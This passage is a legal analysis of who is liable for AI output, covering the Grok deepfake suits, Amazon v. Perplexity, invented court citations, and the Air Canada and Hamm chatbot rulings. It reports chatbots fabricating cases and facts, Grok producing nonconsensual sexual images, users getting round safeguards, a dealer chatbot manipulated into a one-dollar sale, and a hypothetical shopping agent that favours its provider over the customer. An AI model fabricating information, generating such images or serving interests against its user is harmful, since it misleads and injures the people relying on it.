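Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims about its products' safety. This is another way to avoid the question of who wrote the output, because the company certainly made its own safety claims.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California can no longer escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. The rule, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which includes providers, deployers and ordinary users. If Daniel Hale sued in California over the bicycle shop's advertisement, which falsely said he had been convicted of fraud, neither the shop nor the provider could argue in its defense that the tool had generated the accusation autonomously.

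The section does not make anyone liable. Hale would still have to prove every part of his defamation claim. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The provider could point out that the shop published the advertisement without checking it, and the shop could point out where the accusation came from. OpenAI's main defences in *Raine* would still be available, because they rest on Adam's conduct and his earlier difficulties, not on the system's independence.

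A company could also try to recast the banned defence, "the AI did it by itself", as a claim that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. That defence may still be available, because the section expressly preserves evidence on foreseeability. But the company would then face questions about what it had tested and what its users had reported. A company that had received hundreds of complaints about similar output would have trouble making that claim.

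### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has settled by legislation that software is a product, whether it runs on a buyer's phone or on a company's servers. The preamble to the law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, specifically mentions AI systems. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, so there could be disputes over which rules apply to chatbots that companies keep updating.

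Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release. The manufacturer and the maker of a defective component are both strictly liable, so a claim like Garcia's could reach the supplier of an app's model as well as the company behind the app.

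The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Because that could require access to a company's internal tests, the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

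A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. It can also argue that the injured person was partly at fault, which may reduce or eliminate compensation, but it cannot exclude its liability by contract.

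The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the destruction of data, unless the data was used for professional purposes, and damage to property, unless the property was used only for professional purposes. It does not cover harm to reputation, so Hale could not use the directive against the provider for his lost customers. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. In most cases a company can also avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. Claimants have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and the party responsible, and the right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

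European judges will also have to distinguish a product from the information it provides, because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old rules, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its provider would probably argue that the software had worked and only the information was wrong. The injured user would reply that the software is meant to produce answers, so a dangerous answer is a failure of the product. The user's argument seems better, but the directive does not settle the matter.

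The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. The directive would have made it easier to prove that a defendant's carelessness led to a system's output, including in some cases outside product liability, such as discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Those claims therefore remain mostly a matter for national law.

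### Whether liability would suppress speech and useful tools

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, supported an early appeal in Garcia's case. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that uncertainty about constitutional protection discourages expression, and that early rulings on a new technology can influence the law for a long time. Goldman warned that suits like Garcia's might destroy the AI industry. He also worried that companies would stop supplying models to other developers if they became liable for every app built with those models. Conway's order does not go that far, because she relied on allegations that Google had been closely involved in this app. But a supplier could be liable without such involvement if the model itself were defective.

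Law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, objects that strict liability compensates for visible harm but discourages systems whose benefits are harder to see. A chatbot may persuade some people to call a friend or a doctor, but those people will not appear in court. A company that had to pay for every failure and received no credit for these successes might make its chatbot end any conversation that mentioned despair.

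In October 2025, while the lawsuits were pending, Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18. The ban also affected teenagers who had come to no harm. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lawyers for some of the families worried about suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on the characters.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that the companies must answer for the real harms their products cause. A more specific answer to McGinnis's objection is that strict liability for a defective design does not make a company pay for every death. Under the second test in *Barker*, a company can present evidence of the people its chatbot has helped, and the jury has to weigh it. Many of the changes Garcia wanted would also leave adults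 free to discuss whatever they liked. A company can add a reporting button or stop a character from claiming to be a licensed therapist without banning any subject. The objection is stronger when a plaintiff argues that the model should have produced a different sentence, because the only way for a company to guarantee that may be to keep the system off the subject altogether.

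## Users who direct the tool: Grok's sexual images and Amazon v. Perplexity

The owner of the bicycle shop never asked the AI tool to accuse Daniel Hale of fraud. If the owner had typed that accusation into the prompt, the provider could argue more strongly that the owner was to blame. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXSI, has made this argument about sexual images of real people that users requested from its chatbot, Grok. In a different dispute, an American appeals court held that people who send Perplexity's AI assistant to shop on Amazon are the ones who access Amazon's computers.

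### The images and the company's response

People can use Grok on its own website and app or through an account on X, Musk's social network. xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Users soon made sexualised pictures of real women and children.

The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these showed people who appeared to be women. "Minimal attire" could include legal images, such as an ordinary picture of someone in swimwear. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing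 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose figure no court has tested.

At the start of January, X's Safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Later that month, X limited some image features to paying users, which it said would improve accountability, according to the Associated Press' *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company* (2026). A paid account may make an offender easier to identify, but it does not stop the system from making the picture. Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk's xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026) reports that the image tools still seemed to be free on Grok's own website and app.

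xAI also blocked images of real people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". But Reuters journalists found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when the journalists warned that the subjects had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

### Laws against the person who asks or shares

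Users can commit several offences under British criminal law, which Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, summarised in February. It is a crime to possess an intimate or sexual image of a child, whether or not the image is artificial. It is also a crime to share an intimate image of anyone without their consent, or to threaten to do so. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been unlawful to create such an image without the person's consent, or to ask for one to be made.

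Under the U.S. Copyright Office's approach, someone who types a one-sentence prompt has almost no claim to copyright in the output. In Britain the same prompt can be a crime, because the offence concerns the request, not the user's creative contribution.

The main US federal statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not punish someone who makes such an image of an adult and keeps it private.

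xAI has gone after a user itself. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had breached its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI wants damages and says the man designed his prompts to defeat its safeguards. If so, he bears more of the blame than someone whose plain request Grok simply fulfilled. The Munich court in the GEMA case likewise left room for shifting control to a user who provokes an output.

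### Duties of the service in Britain and the EU

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 against services where users share material with each other. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and remove it swiftly after learning of it. For a breach, Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The law firm Katten says an AI-made picture that a user posts counts as user-generated content, just as a photograph does. X therefore has the same duties whether a person or a model made the picture.

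Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content and related complaints, after X fixed a separate fault that had let unverified accounts see some pornography. By then Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X.

Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if they are pornographic, come from an internet search or can be shared with other users. For pornographic images, the relevant duty is to check users' ages. So a user who asks standalone Grok for an intimate picture of a colleague may commit a crime, but Ofcom cannot penalise the company for making it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, may be able to act. In February it began investigating how X and xAI had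 developed and deployed Grok.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January and had not announced a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok, either as part of its own service or as a related system. If the Commission agrees, X cannot excuse the omission by blaming the users who typed the prompts.

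Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from selling AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the deal behind the ban also covers deployers and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images. People who use a system for purely personal purposes are not deployers under the Act, so they are liable mainly under national criminal law.

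Requiring reasonable safety measures is a sensible way to treat a general-purpose image generator. The provider does not break the rule just because one determined user gets past its defences. But it can't use the user's bad intentions as an excuse if it built no serious defences.

### American action against xAI

Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has similarly banned apps and websites that let users generate sexualised images of people without consent, with fines of up to $500,000 for the companies, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI sued to block the law, with the Justice Department's support, but Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction. In his order, quoted in Klasfeld's *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (2026), Frank called the ban on providing the tools "a direct response to the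 unique harms" of the technology. xAI did not dispute that the state has an interest in curbing the images. The law remains in force while the case continues, but the court has not finally decided whether it is valid.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. Rankin reports that the company said it had acted promptly to tighten protections, and that people who try to make sexual images of children "should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law". Both sides could be right, because a user can commit a crime with a product that a company designed carelessly.

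People shown in the images have brought their own suits. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, alleges that xAI is a public nuisance and sells a product that is not reasonably safe. Several women have proposed a class action alleging that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not filter sexual and abusive material from its training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. In a procedural ruling, a California federal judge refused to pause that case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

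The users' conduct could still help xAI in these cases. American courts sometimes hold that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. By mid-January, xAI plainly knew that people were using Grok to make these images, so it would struggle to call later ones unforeseeable. Its argument is better for the first images in December, unless the plaintiffs can show that xAI had earlier warnings.

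### Jess Asato's claim and the user's prompt

Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, is testing this defence at the High Court in London. She is suing SpaceXSI for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law after users generated sexualised images of her. In its written defence of 29 October, the company argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Claims Journal.

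That may be true, but the company could still have determined much of what the images looked like. Asato says the company admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, gathered images from the internet and published the results from an account it controls. If this is accurate, the company added to the content after users wrote their prompts. Data protection law also puts duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and two parties can make those decisions together. The company may therefore also have had duties, even if the user chose the victim.

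The company also argues that Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the images it left online, because reasonable people would recognise them as fictitious. (It removed others, including a video that broke its terms.) The argument has some force, because a fabricated picture does not reveal what Asato's body looks like. But a sexual image can humiliate the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake, and in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the Court of Appeal accepted that information can be private even if it is false. The High Court will have to decide whether that reasoning extends to a picture that nobody believes is real.

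Asato also wants the court to order effective and permanent technical measures against manipulated images of her. Only the company could carry out such an order, however much blame the users deserve.

### The shopping assistant in Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI feature called the Assistant that can find and buy things on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow this. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and a similar California law.

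The federal statute applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a trial judge temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon, reasoning that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, lifted that order. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and held that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

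The first finding does not lead to the second, because companies use tools too. The court chose between Perplexity and its users by looking at how the software was built. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser on the user's computer then communicates with Amazon. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes a passage in which the court acknowledged that the Assistant depends on both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions. But Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, and the court treated that as decisive.

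The judges also applied the rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an AI assistant. They did not decide whether Amazon's customers may lawfully access their own accounts through such an assistant.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, doubts that the software's architecture can remain the test, because many newer agents run on the provider's computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, if two assistants bought the same bicycle pump for the same customer, the court could find that the customer accessed Amazon in one case and the provider did in the other, depending on where the software ran. Wu would instead ask whom the software was acting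 for. A provider would share its user's permission to enter a site unless it used the visit for its own purposes. This test fits the shopping cases better, although Amazon might need access to Perplexity's records to discover such a purpose.

### What Amazon can still claim

The ruling is preliminary. The judges considered only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far and whether it needed protection in the meantime. The law firm Cooley notes in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* that greater control by the provider, or direct communication with a website's servers, could change the result. The case has gone back to the trial court.

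The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law. Ropes & Gray mentions breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which is wrongful interference with someone's property, here a computer system. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore close a customer's account for using the Assistant, although Wu finds nothing in the record to suggest it has. The user is the actor under the hacking statute, and may now be easier to sue for breach of contract than Perplexity is.

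### Why the user's instruction does not free xAI

The Ninth Circuit had to identify who entered a computer system. Most of the rules on Grok's images concern whether a service assessed its risks, built reasonable safeguards or removed illegal pictures. Many of these duties exist because some users will ask for illegal things. A court could agree that Grok is a tool and that the user started the process, and still find that the company had breached them.

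Even the Ninth Circuit's test would help xAI less than it helped Perplexity. xAI's model makes the pictures and the Grok account publishes them on X, so the company is much more directly involved than Perplexity was in a visit to Amazon. Wu's test would not protect xAI either. Grok may have faithfully followed the user's instructions, but the user had no right to use another person's body that way, and so had no permission that could extend to xAI.

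A user's deliberate instruction matters more when a case depends on who originated the content, as it does under Section 230. If the bicycle shop's owner had dictated the accusation against Hale, the provider would have a stronger argument for immunity under that law. The provider of an image generator has a weaker argument, since the user may supply an ordinary photograph and the system produces the sexual content that makes the result unlawful.

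### Several defendants for one picture

An image can involve parties besides the user and the provider. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) has filed a class action against xAI on behalf of three young victims, alleging that people used xAI's technology to make abusive images of real children, including through apps from other companies that licensed it. Such a company is a deployer, which chooses which requests to pass on and can add its own filters, while xAI controls the model.

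Suppose a man in London uses such an app to make a sexual picture of a colleague and posts it on a social network, where a friend reposts it. The man may have committed one offence by requesting the picture and another by sharing it, and the friend may have committed one by reposting it. The social network has to remove the picture swiftly after learning of it. The colleague might also have data protection claims against the app company and xAI. She would not have to show that only one party was responsible, because each claim concerns a different act or failure to act.

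She could not recover the same loss twice, so the defendants might argue over how to divide the damages, including under any indemnity clause in the app's terms.

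## People who sign or deploy machine-written text: lawyers, an airline and scientists

The owner of the bicycle shop published the accusation against Daniel Hale in the shop's advertisement, though the owner hadn't written it or asked for it. The owner is responsible by adoption, because a person who presents a statement as their own is responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote it.

Long before AI, the law could hold people responsible for text they adopted but did not write. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a Welsh café owner had signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, and an English court held her to its terms. American evidence law similarly lets a court treat someone else's statement as a party's own if the party showed that it adopted the statement or believed it to be true. How much a person adopts depends on how they use the text. A lawyer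 who attaches a letter to a court filing as evidence does not normally vouch for everything in it, but takes on much more responsibility for its claims by repeating them in the argument.

### Invented cases in court filings

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first prominent case of a lawyer filing precedents that a chatbot had invented. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. When Avianca argued that he had sued too late, his lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to find precedents, and it returned decisions that did not exist. Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases. When Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and the two men submitted texts that had also come from ChatGPT.

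On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered both lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He penalized the lawyers for failing to check the cases and for bad faith, which he found partly because they had stood by the cases after Avianca questioned them. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean early.

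LoDuca had not used ChatGPT or done the research, but by signing the filing he took on a duty to check the research. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that the signer can't delegate this responsibility. Under a later amendment, the signer's law firm normally shares it.

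The duty exists mainly because judges and opponents rely on what lawyers file. An invented precedent could lead a judge to decide a case wrongly, and even if nobody believes it, the other side has to pay someone to look for it. The lawyer can usually find out in minutes whether a case exists. The duty requires only a reasonable inquiry, which does not guarantee that every argument is right.

Lawyers who use specialised research tools still need to check the answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The researcher Damien Charlotin, who maintains the database *AI Hallucination Cases*, has built an automated reference checker. Such a checker can help show that a decision exists, but the lawyer has to read the decision to know whether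 it supports the argument.

### Ayinde and the lawyer who trusted his client

The leading English ruling, *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), covered two cases. In the first, a barrister representing a homeless man against his local council had cited five non-existent court decisions. The barrister denied using AI. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior judge, concluded that either the denial was untrue or the barrister had deliberately included fake citations. Another judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

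The second case, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, is a clearer example of adoption. The filings cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools and other sources, and his solicitor had relied on it. The client apologised and accepted the blame, but Sharp still held the solicitor to his professional duty. She compared the duty to check AI research with the duty of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work.

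Sharp referred the lawyers in both cases to their professional regulators. She thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them. She also listed what courts can do in other cases, from public criticism and costs orders to a referral to the police.

### The number of cases and the sanctions

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology firm Vaquill. That is about three times the 712 listed in late December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that judges had written about 90% of those decisions that year. The count does not measure how often lawyers make these errors, because the database also includes people who represent themselves, and courts have become better at spotting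 fake citations.

Other courts have imposed heavier penalties than Castel's $5,000. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm prepared an outline with AI tools and sent it to a second firm, whose lawyers used it in a brief without knowing where the material came from. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The special master, a former judge who was handling the dispute for the court, ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the federal court in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, although only one had used ChatGPT. She doubted that fines were still enough to deter lawyers.

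One American state's court rules now require people who file documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Rule 11 already implied this duty for lawyers in federal courts, but an express promise makes it harder for a lawyer to claim ignorance of what chatbots do.

### Moffatt and the airline's chatbot

A lawyer can read a brief before filing it, but a company that puts a chatbot on its website accepts that customers will receive answers no one at the company has read. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned whether the company is responsible for those answers.

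As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts, Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page stating this policy. Moffatt bought his tickets, flew and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused to pay it.

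The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his description of the argument, though later commentators often attribute it to the airline.

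Comparing the chatbot to an agent would not have helped Air Canada anyway, because an airline is normally liable when a human employee at its desk gives wrong fare advice. Unlike an employee, a chatbot has no money to pay damages, so Moffatt could have recovered nothing if the chatbot alone had been responsible.

Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. The airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, so it was liable to him for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

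The decision does not bind other courts, and Rivers had little evidence because Air Canada told him nothing about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have used older technology. The main point still holds, because Moffatt relied on the airline and would have done so whatever software it used.

### The beauty doctors in Hamm

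A German court reached a similar result in a case with much better evidence. Two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. Asked two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments". Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany.

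The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sent the company a warning a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then instructed it to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to remove the word from answers. The company admitted a regrettable technical slip but refused to sign a binding promise or pay the association's €260 in costs.

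Aesthetify raised nearly every argument a deployer could. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously on statistical probabilities, so no human decided its answers. It also said that another firm had built and configured the chatbot using only Aesthetify's material, which contained no false claims about the doctors' titles. It argued that nobody could tell whether the question, the data or a missing safeguard had caused the mistake, and that customers knew AI makes errors and could look up the doctors' profiles.

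The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all this on 12 May 2026. (It usually hears appeals, but a consumer protection statute sends claims like this one to it first.) German unfair competition law covers a company's own commercial conduct, and the judges held that this includes what the company does through technical means. They relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts from customers' answers. No employee had approved the individual contracts, but that court had still treated the service as the company's own conduct.

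The Hamm judges accepted that the contract software had used blocks of text written by people, whereas the chatbot might compose its own. They did not think this mattered, because Aesthetify had decided to use the chatbot in that form and, by fixing it quickly, had shown that it had enough control over what the chatbot told customers.

The repair is good evidence that Aesthetify could stop a known error, although its filter was crude. The company's website had also advertised doctors who did hold specialist titles, and a filter on the word would remove true statements about them too. The repair is weaker evidence that the company could have predicted the error, but the association sought an injunction, which does not require fault. A customer who wanted compensation might have to show what the company should have tested before putting the chatbot online.

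The court banned the three claims, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered Aesthetify to pay the €260. The ruling was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) cites *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling as signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. That is a fair prediction for small and simple errors. Rivers required carelessness in *Moffatt*, but he found it without examining what the airline could have done better. With a larger loss at stake, a company would probably bring evidence of its testing, and a court would have to decide how much was enough.

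### Whether an AI agent should bind the company that deploys it

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". A company is liable for errors in summaries by writers it hires, and a contract that its human agent signs on its behalf binds the company. If the law treated software more leniently, they argue, a business could escape liability for mistakes by replacing its staff with AI.

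They accept that this could make some AI lawyers and doctors too expensive to offer, but they think the law has no duty to make room for untrustworthy systems. That is persuasive when the customer can afford a competent person to do the work, but less so when someone cannot afford a lawyer and would prefer imperfect help to none.

The word "agent" can also confuse, because in law an agent is a person who agrees to act for somebody else, called the principal. *AI agent agency* argues that because an AI system has no legal personhood, the legal agent is the party that deploys it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* likewise treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The distinction makes little difference to a customer like Moffatt. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all American states have adopted, programs can form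 a contract between their users even if no human reviewed the programs' actions.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant that is supposed to serve the customer. It finds an item at $425 and at $450, and picks the more expensive one because the company behind the assistant has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa will take responsibility if its planned assistant buys something the customer does not want. Their own rule does not quite answer that, because both the customer and Visa could count as deployers. The seller can reasonably expect payment from the customer, who may then need to bring a claim against the company that ran the software.

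A deployer is also not bound by everything a user can make its chatbot say. In December 2023 a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with every request, then got it to agree to sell a new Tahoe for one dollar. Under contract law, a buyer has long been unable to hold a seller to an offer that the buyer knows is a mistake. Moffatt, by contrast, had asked an honest question and believed the plausible answer that the airline's chatbot gave.

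### What scientific journals require of an author

A lawyer who signs a brief does not claim to have had all its ideas, but a scientist who puts their name on a paper usually claims credit for the work and also promises to answer for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) makes both a condition of authorship, and many medical journals follow its criteria.

An author must have contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data. The author must also have drafted the paper or revised it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the whole work. This accountability includes making sure that any questions about the work's accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved. People who meet only some of the criteria belong in the acknowledgements.

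Since 2023 the ICMJE has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors must disclose their use of AI and answer for the material it produced. A system could supply the best idea in a paper and still not qualify as an author. The rule is a sensible way to decide whom readers can hold to account, but a poor guide to where an idea came from, so the disclosure is important.

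Two papers by mathematicians and computer scientists from late 2026 show how medical journals' authorship criteria work when an AI system has done most of the creative work, although researchers in those fields do not have to follow the journals' rules.

### The spanning tree paper

On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest total length of cable that joins a group of towns. Their algorithm finds it in time proportional to the size of the network without making random choices, which researchers had been trying to do for decades.

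The paper states that its main ideas "were entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson quotes the passage in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The three researchers say their part was to carefully verify the argument, then simplify and clarify it.

The humans easily meet the ICMJE's criteria on drafting, approval and accountability. It is harder to decide whether they made a substantial contribution to the work's conception or analysis, which is the first criterion. Checking a difficult proof is a form of analysis, and without it nobody could have relied on the result. But if the first criterion means having the main idea, only Astra meets it. Astra cannot meet the last criterion, accountability, so the paper would have no author.

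The byline is still useful, and the disclosure makes it honest. Three named people have put their reputations behind the paper, and they can examine any mistake a reader finds and post a correction. They have adopted the proof without claiming to have thought of it. Other researchers disclose a smaller role for AI. For example, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) acknowledges OpenAI's models for help with some proofs and with the writing.

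### The paper signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper whose byline reads "Claude, Anthropic". The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller, nonzero closed part of the space into itself. It proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no such part into itself.

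According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording. Claude had read an OpenAI construction for a related problem on 5 November, and the paper credits that construction.

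The byline shows more accurately who had the idea than a list of Anthropic's researchers would. Under the ICMJE's criteria, though, Claude could not be an author, and the byline omits the researchers who could answer for the paper. Naming Anthropic partly makes up for this, since a company can correct a document and face the consequences if it doesn't. But readers have no named person to write to, and the company will have to keep caring about the paper after it retires the model.

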